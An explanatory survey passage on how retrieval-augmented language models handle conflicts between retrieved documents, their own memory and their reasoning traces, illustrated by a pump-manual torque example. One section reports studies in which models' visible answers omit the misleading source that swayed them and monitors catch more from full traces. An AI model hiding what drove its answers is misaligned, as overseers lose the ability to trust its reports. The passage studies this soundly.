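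Some methods use the model's confidence to choose between its own answer and the document. Situated faithfulness, for example, has the model rely less on the document when it is more confident in its own answer. These methods are weak when the model is confident but wrong, as ClashEval found GPT-4o often was about drug doses.

### Straight lines and a curve

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule of this kind can work everywhere, however well its developers tune it. They score a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let π be the share of documents whose answer is right, among those that give an answer. They call a rule fixed if it ignores π, even if it examines each question and document closely.

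The first step of the argument is that a fixed rule's average score is a straight line in π:

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

S(1) is the rule's average score when the document is right, and S(0) is its average score when the document is wrong. If 70% of the documents are right (π = 0.7), the overall score is 70% of S(1) plus 30% of S(0). Changing π changes only these weights, so the score moves along a straight line between S(0) and S(1).

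If π is the share of documents that are right, always following the document scores 2π − 1. Always using memory scores 0.2 at every π if the model is right 60% of the time. Following the document is therefore better when 90% of the documents are right, since it scores 0.8, and worse when 30% are right, since it scores −0.4. The two rules score the same at π = 0.6.

The second step concerns the best score that someone who knows π could reach by choosing the best rule for each value. This score forms a convex curve, which means that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Three collections, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the documents are right, show why. Each rule's score follows a straight line, so the rule that is best at 50% scores exactly the average of what it scores at 20% and 80%. The best rules for 20% and 80% do at least as well there, so the best score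 at 50% can't exceed the average of the best scores at 20% and 80%. The same reasoning applies to any other pair. With the two simple rules, the best scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the middle score of 0.2 is below 0.4, the average of the other two.

A fixed rule can therefore match the curve in some places but falls below it wherever another rule is better. This is close to true by definition, and Pham Van and Tran call their theorems short consequences of Bayes' rule. The result matters in practice because the lines cross within the range of reliability that real collections have. A company whose documents are always 99% right, though, loses almost nothing by following them.

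The argument also assumes that collections differ only in π, so wrong documents in one collection must resemble wrong documents in any other, and the same must hold for right ones. But a satirical web page and a withdrawn manual are both wrong and look nothing alike, so a rule's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

### A disagreement doesn't show who is right

AdaCAD seems to avoid this problem by adapting to each question. The third step of the argument is that it adapts to the wrong thing. When the document and the model disagree and one of them is right, Bayes' rule gives

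odds that the document is right = prior odds × evidence ratio

The prior odds come from how often each source is right in general. The evidence ratio is how likely the observed signs would be if the document were right, divided by how likely they would be if the model were right. Signs that are equally likely in both cases have a ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged.

When a document and the model disagree, the prior odds that the document is right depend on how accurate each one usually is. Suppose documents are right 90% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The document is right and the model wrong on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions, and the reverse is true on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds favour the document by 6 to 1. If the model were also right 90% of the time, each case would make up 9% of questions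 and the odds would be even.

AdaCAD computes its weight from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. Suppose the document strongly favours 110 and the model's memory strongly favours 85. AdaCAD computes the same weight as it would if the document favoured 85 and memory favoured 110, and it pushes towards the document in both cases. The weight reflects how much the two sources disagree, but not which source favours which answer.

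Even with symmetry, the divergence could help a program choose between the document and the model. If models' correct memories were stronger than their wrong ones, the divergence would tend to be larger when the model was right. The theorem therefore assumes that, among conflicts, the size of the divergence is unrelated to which of them is right. This assumption can only be tested by measurement.

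### The GRACE benchmark

Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to test this. For each question, it changes only the context, which consists of facts from Wikidata. The context may contain the right answer, a wrong answer, both, or neither. The model's closed-book answer stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the context.

On 675 questions, with Llama 3.1 8B and a wrong context, AdaCAD's weight at the first token averaged 0.345 when the model would have answered correctly by itself and 0.343 when it would have answered wrongly. This weight was a weak sign that the context was wrong, since it was higher with the wrong context than with the right one for 62% of questions. Averaged over all tokens, the weight was 0.154 when the model was right and 0.171 when it was wrong. AdaCAD would therefore push slightly less towards the document when the model was right, but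 the difference is much too small to settle a conflict between them.

The table shows the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. All results use the same Llama model. The plain reader is a single call that instructs the model to weigh both sources and treat neither as automatically right.

| Method | Right answer in context | Answer missing | Wrong answer in context |
|---|---|---|---|
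| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 |
| TCR | 56.7 | 24.7 | −41.5 |
| FaithfulRAG | 60.9 | 25.2 | −66.4 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | 11.3 | −8.9 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

AdaCAD was the best of the 13 existing methods when the context was right but one of the worst when it was wrong. The methods that rely on memory avoided most of the damage from wrong contexts but made poor use of right ones. The figure for TCR may make it look worse than it is. Its developers released no trained version, so Pham Van and Tran had to retrain it, using a different model to write the training data and fixing three faults in the code.

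The danger is clearest on the 267 questions that Llama could answer correctly from memory. With a wrong context, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |

All three gave the right answer about equally rarely, but with AdaCAD, most of the abstentions became wrong answers. The mechanic could then snap a bolt instead of having to look up the torque. When the same questions came with correct documents, AdaCAD was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader, so a developer who tested only with correct documents would conclude that AdaCAD was an improvement.

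Of the two models tested, only Llama was cautious as a plain reader. When the context was wrong, Qwen3.5 gave a wrong answer on 72.4% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly, even without amplification.

Many of the wrong facts in GRACE are absurd. In one context, Vladimir Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*, and in another, the parcel company UPS owns the business behind Barbie. A model with any knowledge of the subject can detect that something is wrong, but an error such as 110 N·m instead of 85 N·m would be much harder to detect.

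### Keeping the two sources apart

Pham Van and Tran then built a system that estimates how reliable the model's own knowledge is and lets the operator set π. It works in four stages:

1. The model reads the question and the context and writes up to eight notes on what it believes. Each note confirms a fact in the context, contradicts one, adds another fact, or links the question to its answer. The model does this six times, and the program counts how many runs produce each note.
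2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and converts it into a phrase. Strong notes begin "I am confident" and weak ones "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the notes. It reports what the context gives as the answer, what its own knowledge gives, and whether they conflict.
4. A selector, also a small trained program, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the answers that come from the context according to π, then returns the most probable answer if its probability is above one half. Otherwise the system abstains.

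The researchers chose to leave the context unchanged and attach confidence ratings only to the model's own notes after simpler designs failed. They first had the model check each fact in the context and deleted the ones it rejected. The checks were fairly accurate, but the deletions also removed links the reader needed to answer the question, and the result was no better than deleting facts at random. Attaching the model's confidence ratings to the facts also lowered the score, because a low rating can mean either that the fact is false or that the model lacks the knowledge to judge it.

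Across all four kinds of context, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 27.5. On the 267 questions with a wrong context, it was right 32.2% of the time and wrong 16.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from the notes. Without them, the Qwen3.5 version scored 23.6, about the same as the plain reader's 22.6.

In mixtures of correct and incorrect contexts, the system with Qwen3.5 beat the best existing method by about 26 points when 10% of the contexts were correct and by 21 points when half were. When 99% were correct, the lead was 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. In each test, the researchers gave the system the true share of correct contexts, which the other methods could not use. They had also developed the system on GRACE, and they describe its scores there as an upper bound.

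Seeing both the document's answer and the model's may be more useful to a mechanic than seeing only the final choice. When asked which award John Steinbeck received and given a context that named the Alabama Hall of Fame, the system reported that answer and added that, to its knowledge, he had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When the context was wrong, the plain reader using Qwen3.5 gave a wrong answer without warning on 69.2% of questions, compared with 11.1% for the new system. The new system also flagged a conflict on 12.7% of questions where the context was right. Pham Van and Tran have not tested whether people read these warnings or act on them.

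The notes can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. In one case, the model named the wrong person as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser in all six runs, so the error looked like solid knowledge. The system is also slow, taking about a dozen calls and 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen3.5, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

### Results outside GRACE

For a stricter test, Pham Van and Tran froze the system, wrote down their predictions, and ran it on all 10,942 question-and-document pairs in ClashEval. An altered value appears in 89% of the documents. The table gives right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions.

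| Model | Method | Unaltered documents | Altered documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | New system | 83.2 | −36.1 | −22.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Astute RAG | 57.8 | −32.5 | −22.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Plain reader | 84.6 | −71.7 | −53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | New system | 44.8 | −38.6 | −29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | GenRead | −9.1 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Plain reader | 75.3 | −55.0 | −40.2 |

With Qwen3.5, the new system made far fewer errors than the plain reader on altered documents and did almost as well on unaltered ones. It tied with Astute RAG overall, but it would do much better than Astute RAG in any collection where most documents are right. It still answered 79% of the questions with altered documents, and 73% of those answers were wrong.

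With Llama, GenRead came first by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of questions. The new system did poorly even on unaltered documents, partly because of a formatting fault. Llama often gave answers like "Piqray | 300 MG", and the program kept only the part before the bar, which dropped the dose.

More seriously, the selector was poorly calibrated. It had been trained on short database facts, whereas ClashEval uses ordinary prose. With Llama, it gave answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% of them were right. Setting π to the true share barely improved this. The assumption that wrong documents look alike everywhere had failed, so adjusting π was no longer guaranteed to give correct probabilities.

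The system did no better where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen3.5 answered wrongly from memory 60.5% of the time, and the search found the right statute for only about 30% of questions. The new system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Increasing π to 0.99, which makes the system follow the documents almost completely, raised its score to 8.8. A version for pump manuals would probably have the same problem.

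The system also made errors when the model's knowledge was outdated. On questions about who owns or leads an organisation, it scored 16.1 points lower than the plain reader when the context was right, because it sometimes chose an old name from the model's memory over the current one in the document. Pham Van and Tran therefore recommend setting π to 0.9 or more for statutes, company policies and clinical guidelines, and say their evidence does not support using the model's memory to correct such documents.

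### How confident is confident enough?

The selector answers when its confidence is above one half because the benchmark treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right one is good. For a torque or a dose, it is much worse. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining gains nothing. If the probability of being right is q, answering gains on average

q · 1 − (1 − q) · L

This is more than zero when q + qL is greater than L, so the system should answer only if

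q > L / (1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

Abstaining can also do harm, such as by grounding an aircraft or delaying a treatment. If that harm is A, the threshold falls to (L − A) / (1 + L). With L = 19 and A = 1, it is 0.90. Someone has to choose these numbers, and a developer who leaves the threshold at one half has in effect given the harm of a snapped bolt no more weight than the benefit of a correctly tightened one.

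The operator's estimate of π enters through the odds. If the selector learned its probabilities where the share of right documents was π₀, and the share is now π, the corrected odds for an answer taken from a document are

new odds = old odds × [ π / (1 − π) ] ÷ [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ]

Suppose the selector gives revision B's 110 N·m a probability of 0.30, having learned from data where 25% of the documents were right, and the operator believes that 90% of the manuals are right. These numbers are only illustrative. The old odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The prior odds go from 1:3 to 9:1, a factor of 27. The new odds are about 11.6, which is a probability of

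11.6 / 12.6 ≈ 0.92

At L = 1, the system gives the mechanic 110 N·m. At L = 19, it would need 0.95 confidence to answer, so it abstains, which happens to be the better outcome here.

The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If the operator had estimated that 94% of manuals were right instead of 90%, the probability would have passed 0.95 and the system would have answered even at L = 19. If the selector was overconfident and its 0.30 should have been 0.10, the correct result would be 0.75. An error of that size is quite possible, given how far off the selector was on ClashEval.

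The system also adjusts the probabilities only of answers that come from the context. If it had given the remembered answer of 85 N·m a probability of 0.60, that probability would stay at 0.60 while the probability of 110 N·m rose to 0.92, although the two answers can't both be right. Pham Van and Tran accept this because they prefer not to suppress what the model knows. As a result, when π is high, the system can return a remembered answer that a full calculation would have rejected.

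### Who could know the prior?

Pham Van and Tran suggest a π of 0.25 for unverified sources, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for a curated collection. They leave open how to estimate π from a system's ordinary traffic. An operator could check a random sample of retrieved answers by hand, but measuring a share near 90% to within two percentage points would require checking about 860 answers. The outcome of the example above depended on a difference of four points.

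A single figure for a whole collection also hides variation within it. Manuals for a new pump may be almost entirely correct while those for an old one are full of withdrawn revisions. The share of correct material can also drop suddenly when a manufacturer issues a correction or someone plants false pages. Pham Van and Tran don't offer their system as a defence against targeted attacks.

Even a correct estimate gives little protection when nearly all the manuals are right. If 99% of them are, the operator should set π to 0.99. At that setting, the Qwen3.5 version followed wrong contexts on GRACE about as readily as the plain reader did, scoring −63.7 against −63.9, so it would almost certainly fail to stop the one withdrawn page.

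Strict thresholds don't solve this either. On ClashEval with Qwen3.5, the system could answer 93% of questions with an error rate of at most 5% when no documents were altered, but only 16% when one in ten was. Pham Van and Tran conclude that the method reduces harm where the sources are unreliable and the model is accurate on the subject, but they do not claim that it is reliable enough for medical or legal decisions. In the pump's case, whoever maintains the manuals is most likely to know whether a page is right, and could do more by marking revision B as withdrawn than by estimating a percentage for the whole library.

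## When the model's written reasoning contradicts the documents

Suppose the mechanic's question goes to an agent that searches more than once. Its first search returns only revision B of the pump manual, and the model writes in its reasoning trace that the torque is 110 N·m. It then searches for the tightening sequence and finds revision D, which gives a torque of 85 N·m. When the model answers, its old conclusion is still in the context alongside the new page. The trace has become a third source, in addition to the documents and the model's memory. Some agents drop older passages to save space but keep the reasoning, so the 110 N·m figure can remain in the context after the page it came from has been removed.

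### Two traces and two versions of the evidence

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, measured whether models follow the written reasoning or the documents when the two conflict. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and paired the original evidence for each with a version in which a program had replaced the correct answer with a false one, such as a different birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon. They kept a question only if a separate model could find the intended answer in each version, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

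Each tested model then wrote one trace from the original evidence and one from the edited evidence. The researchers dropped any pair in which a trace didn't clearly state its own answer. For the remaining pairs, they combined each trace with both versions of the evidence, so that the evidence supports the trace's answer in two of the four combinations and contradicts it in the other two.

The models answered in two ways, with the same traces and the same evidence:

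- In continuation, the program gives the model the question and the evidence, places the stored trace in the model's own thinking block, closes the block and lets the model write its answer.
- In a separate answer call, the program sends a new request with thinking turned off. It contains the question, then the trace as ordinary text, then the evidence.

The model cannot reason further in either case. In continuation, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, followed the current evidence in 24.0% of the HotpotQA conflicts and repeated the trace's outdated answer in 69.4%. In a separate call, it followed the evidence in 78.0%. The table also shows how many percentage points of accuracy the trace added when it agreed with the evidence.

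| Model and questions | Followed evidence, continuation | Followed evidence, separate call | Gain from trace, continuation | Gain from trace, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
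| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

Researchers often test whether a model uses its trace by deleting the trace and measuring how much accuracy falls. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, accuracy falls 4.7 points in both set-ups, so a developer who ran only this test would conclude that the model uses the trace the same way in both. But deletion measures how much the trace helps the model find the answer. The test includes no cases where the trace and the documents disagree, so it can't show which one the model follows. A model could use its trace to find the right passage and still answer from the passage when the two conflict.

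For two of the three models, most of the difference depends on whether the evidence or the trace comes last. When Li and colleagues put the evidence before the trace in the separate call, Gemma4-E4B followed the evidence in 37.8% of HotpotQA conflicts, down from 74.2%, and Qwen3-14B in 28.8%, down from 60.1%. The figure for gpt-oss-20b fell only to 70.8%. For that model, having the trace in the thinking block seems to matter more, though the instructions changed at the same time. Telling the models that the trace was their own earlier reasoning did not make them follow it more.

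If the agent had found revision D first and revision B second, though, a separate call would have made the dangerous answer more likely. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model tested only with separate calls, suggest that the model's memory matters too. It followed the evidence in 77.9% of conflicts when the trace gave the invented answer, but in only 38.9% when the trace gave the real answer and the evidence was false. In the second case, its memory probably supported the trace, and rejecting the evidence was correct.

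The models in the table are small. Outsiders generally can't run the continuation test on commercial models because they can't insert text into those models' thinking. Within the Qwen3 family, size helped only modestly. In the continuation test, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the evidence in 8.7% of HotpotQA conflicts, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 21.4%.

### The last line of the trace

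Most of the benefit of a reasoning trace comes from its last line, which usually states the conclusion. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, with no planted conflict, Qwen3-4B answered 48.0% correctly with its full trace and 46.0% with only the last line. With everything except the last line it scored 42.1%, hardly better than the 41.8% it scored with no trace. The earlier lines helped Qwen3-14B more. It scored 50.2% without the last line and 43.7% with no trace, though the last line alone still did almost as well as the full trace.

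This makes a wrong conclusion hard to correct. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a reasoning trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph and left the evidence unchanged. Between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and the question set. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5–16% of these answers wrong.

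When the researchers replaced the trace with the supporting sentences, cut to the same length, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.2–2.7 points on MuSiQue. An agent could therefore work more safely by carrying quotations, rather than its own conclusions, from one step to the next. However, the researchers used the datasets' own labels to pick the sentences, and a real agent would have to find them itself.

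### Distractors

Irrelevant passages, or distractors, make an outdated trace harder to correct. In a separate call, gpt-oss-20b followed the MuSiQue evidence in 62.1% of conflicts without distractors and 41.3% with them. With distractors, it followed the trace more often than the evidence. Gemma4-E4B's rate fell less, from 59.5% to 52.7%. Traces that agreed with the evidence also helped more with distractors present, raising MuSiQue accuracy by 34–46 points. Models thus depend most on their earlier reasoning when the documents are cluttered, as they usually are after several searches.

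Distractors also mislead the model as it writes its reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took questions from 11 existing tests and added a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Passages of this last kind usually lowered scores the most. On MuSiQue, they reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4 and gpt-oss-120b's from 85.0 to 64.3. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

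The more a distractor passage resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less often they were right. A long reasoning trace is therefore not a sign of a careful answer. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, since a misleading passage could cause both the extra length and the errors.

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as search and a calculator. These agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse when there were distractors. The researchers think one reason is that agents treat a guess based on a distractor at one step as a premise at the next. This is how an agent would keep using revision B's torque even after a second search. Prompting rarely helped, but rewarding models during training for picking out the useful passage did help.

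### Checking the trace or reasoning again

Li and colleagues tested two remedies with Qwen3-14B on 638 HotpotQA pairs. In one, they warned the model that its reasoning might be outdated and told it to check each step against the evidence, following the evidence if the two disagreed. In the other, they had the model start its reasoning afresh and gave it the old trace as previous notes that might be wrong.

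| Method | Followed the evidence | Followed the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 14.1% | 72.2% |
| Continuation with an instruction to verify | 12.9% | 73.6% |
| Separate answer call | 60.1% | 34.0% |
| Reasoning afresh | 86.6% | 4.4% |

When the model reasoned afresh, it did almost as well as in its first attempts on the same evidence, which were right 90.2% of the time. One likely reason the instruction failed is that the model had no room to follow it. The thinking block was already closed, and the model wrote only about nine tokens after it, enough for an answer but not for a check. When it reasoned afresh, it wrote about 77 tokens, including a new conclusion drawn from the current evidence.

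Models given room to reason may still fail to recheck their source, however. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, had models reason about an image, swapped it for a similar one with a different answer, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning trace. The models could then continue reasoning without a length limit. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, got 34.1% of the questions right, compared with 88.8% when it saw only the second image. It got 85.4% right when the user sent a new message asking it to look again. The researchers found that the user's request made the model attend much more to the image, while the sentence in its own trace had little effect. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their ordinary counterparts. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 48.3 points for the reasoning version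 and 17.9 for the ordinary one.

Some instructions can help a model accept a correction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through mathematics and programming problems with a correction to the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the correction came late. The models often doubted the correction and carried on as before. Adding a short note in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the correction came from the user, fixed this on the easier mathematics questions but only partly on harder ones. The same note would presumably make a model accept a false correction too, so developers should attach it only to sources that someone has checked.

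Good evidence helps most when the model has it before writing anything. Li and colleagues looked at 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong after reasoning from distractors alone, both when it continued from its reasoning trace and when it answered in a separate call. Adding the right passages while keeping the old trace corrected 4.1% of these answers in continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. Writing a new trace from the right passages corrected about 50% with either method, so the choice of method made a large difference only when the old trace remained.

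### Can a reader tell which source decided?

A mechanic might hope to learn from the model's reasoning trace whether a torque value came from the manual or from the model's memory. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested whether traces show this by comparing the reasoning a model wrote for opposite answers to the same question. The study used 200 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. It tested eight models, two of which were versions of others in the group with thinking turned on.

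The main comparison used the obscure subjects. As in Jeripity Venkata's earlier tests, a model saw a false claim either after giving its own answer or with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge. Sometimes it accepted the claim in one condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning in both conditions, turned the remaining text into vectors and measured their similarity. The similarity averaged 0.784 when the two answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same. For reasoning about unrelated questions, it was 0.140.

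For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 once accepted and once rejected the claim that Tsutomu Seki is a politician. Both times it wrote that he was a Japanese amateur astronomer who helped discover Comet Ikeya–Seki and taught guitar. These facts would look like reasons for either answer.

The evidence is thin, because only 71 pairs had opposite answers, and DeepSeek R1 contributed three of them. The study excluded answers that matched neither the true nor the false claim, which made up 22–51% of the answers about obscure subjects, depending on the model. These included hedged answers, whose reasoning may be the most revealing. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer, and that result rests on 12 pairs. The measure also removes the phrases in which a model might name its source. It can therefore show that the reasoning contains much the same facts whichever answer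 the model gives, but it can't rule out that a trace contains clues about the source.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, these ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. In six of the eight models, confidence was also lower when the model accepted the false claim. Jeripity Venkata recommends that people monitoring a model watch its confidence more than its arguments. Confidence may be the better signal of the two, but it is far too weak to use in deciding whether a mechanic should trust a torque value. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave itself the top rating in 91% of its answers, and Claude often accepted false claims with high confidence when told to use its own knowledge.

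Models often mention the misleading document in their reasoning traces. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading sentence to medical questions, either an invented clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. Models mentioned the sentence in 81–98% of their traces but in 7–90% of their visible answers. Bare assertions misled models more than invented claims did, and models mentioned them less. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after an invented claim, and its visible answers left the assertion out 87% of the time.

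A second model, told what corrupted reasoning looks like, read an open model's traces and caught 78% of the misled decisions, with false alarms on 5% of the others. When it read only the visible answers, it caught at most 32%. Traces are therefore worth reading for signs that a suspect document was involved, even though they are a poor guide to how much that document influenced the decision. Companies with the strongest models usually withhold the full trace, so a hospital or an airline may be able to check only the visible answer.

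### Agents that gather evidence over many steps

Removing a bad page from the context does not undo its effect once the model has reasoned from it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small model had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace off at various points and attached the first part to the same question, without the misleading sentence. The model still moved towards the wrong answer. When the misleading sentence was an invented clinical claim, the first third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not. An agent that finds out revision B is obsolete therefore has to discard both the page and any reasoning based on it.

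To check its reasoning against the documents, a model needs a record of which page each conclusion came from. A summary can keep "the torque is 110 N·m" but omit the revision that gave that figure. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, a 2026 paper, argues that an agent may carry short summaries forward but must be able to recover the original observations when a later result casts doubt on them.

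*Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that keeps these links. It stores each fact with its source passage in a tree, placing each step under the one it built on. Suppose the agent finds that Alice runs a company, then looks up her country of birth, then that country's capital. If a later page shows that Bob runs the company, the program returns to the first fact, replaces it, deletes everything below it and resumes the search with Bob. The agent answered 44.0% of 2,149 questions correctly, compared with 30.1% for one that kept its whole history in view. A simpler version that updated facts without the tree scored 40.4%, so most of the gain came from showing the model a short summary and a few relevant facts instead of everything it had written.

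An agent can also avoid settling on a conclusion too early. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, found that later evidence overturned 31.7% of the conclusions that a research agent using GPT-4o had accepted along the way. Their system has a model estimate, before each such step, how hard the conclusion would be to undo. The estimate, R, averages three scores between 0 and 1, for how far the conclusion rules out alternatives, how much contrary evidence it would bury, and how much later work would depend on it. If T is the estimated chance that further research would expose a mistake, the agent accepts the conclusion only when

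R × (1 − T) < threshold

For instance, if R = 0.6 and the threshold is 0.35, the agent would accept a conclusion if it had a 50% chance of catching the error should the conclusion be wrong (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), but not if that chance were 20% (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). The system also withdraws conclusions that later evidence contradicts, and any conclusions that depended only on those. With both measures, the share of conclusions overturned fell to 13.1%, and the agent took 14% longer. Abaskohi and colleagues did not check whether the estimates were accurate.

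For a question about one pump, a simpler design may be enough. The agent can finish searching, discard its earlier reasoning, and reason again from the passages it collected, each labelled with its document and revision. In the Qwen3-14B test, reasoning afresh roughly doubled the amount of text the model generated, which is acceptable when a wrong torque value could snap a bolt. The labels are essential because, without a revision letter or date, 110 N·m looks as well supported as 85 N·m, and the agent that Yang and colleagues built replaces an old fact only when the new one is better supported.

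## When retrieved sources contradict each other

How the system should handle a conflict between sources depends on why they disagree. If the search returns revisions B and D together, the system has two torque values for the same bolts, 110 N·m and 85 N·m. It should use revision D, because the manufacturer withdrew revision B. But if the two pages covered pumps with different bolts, both values would be right, and the mechanic would need to know which one applies.

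### Five types of search result

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides search results into five types and describes the right response to each. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Type | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page gives 85 N·m and another gives 63 pound-feet, which is the same torque | Give the answer directly, without hedging |
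| Complementary answers | One page gives 85 N·m for dry threads and another gives 70 N·m for oiled ones | Combine the answers and explain when each applies |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Two studies disagree on whether replacing bearings on a fixed schedule prevents more failures than waiting for signs of wear | Present both positions neutrally |
| Outdated information | Revision B gives 110 N·m and revision D gives 85 N·m | Use the current value, and mention the old one if useful |
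| Misinformation | The manual gives 85 N·m and a forum post gives 58 N·m, with the digits swapped | Ignore the post and answer from the reliable source |

Answers are complementary if one person could reasonably accept all of them. That often depends on a qualifier such as "dry threads". If the system loses the qualifier when it splits the page or extracts the table, two compatible values seem to contradict each other.

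Cattan and colleagues also built a dataset called CONFLICTS. They took 458 questions from existing collections that tend to produce disagreement, and paired each with about nine Google results. Two annotators labelled every question independently and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the labels. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary answers in 115, conflicting opinions or findings in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5.

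The researchers count 65% of the questions as conflicting, but this includes the complementary answers. The sources contradicted each other on 40% of the questions. Neither figure shows how common conflicts are in everyday searches, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce them. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation was rare because search engines rank false pages lower. With only five cases of misinformation, the dataset is a poor test of answers like the glue advice.

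Models often responded in the wrong way for the type of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, they gave the right kind of response to 59–68% of the questions. When the researchers told them the correct type, that share rose by 24 percentage points on average, to 88–91%. When a model had to predict the type before answering, the average gain was 9 points. The models tested on predicting the type were right 53–65% of the time.

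Most of these responses failed for some reason other than a missing fact. On questions with a single right answer, 87–92% of the responses contained it even with the ordinary prompt. One response gave the correct premiere date for a television season, 4 April 2017, and then added that the season was released on 30 May. If a response gave two torque values in the same way, the mechanic could not tell which was correct.

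Including the type of conflict in the prompt helped most with contested subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned on, responded correctly to 36% of those questions with the ordinary prompt and 88% when the prompt included the type. On outdated information and misinformation combined, it improved only from 74% to 80%. In those cases the label indicates that a source is wrong, but the model still has to work out which one.

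### Identifying the type automatically

A deployed system has to predict the type of conflict itself, preferably without adding much delay. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues compared 11 decision models with two Gemini models on 406 of the CONFLICTS questions (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, 2026). Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

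| Model | Types predicted correctly | Cost per 1,000 questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision models | 50–67% | $0 to $0.41 | 0.3–0.7 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | $1.66 | 1.6 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | $3.65 | 2.2 seconds |

Developers can combine the two kinds of model. Khatri and colleagues sent Gemini 3.8 Flash only the quarter of questions on which a decision model was least confident. With 8 of the 11 decision models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini for every question, at 25–37% of the cost. But even the best system got about three in ten types wrong.

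It is also unclear how much a predicted type improves the answer. When Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers, one AI judge rated 87.9% of them appropriate with no type, 91.6% with a predicted type and 95.3% with the correct type. A second judge gave 91.1%, 89.7% and 96.8%. Both judges found that correct types helped, though by much less than the 24 points Cattan and colleagues found. Only one judge found that predicted types helped.

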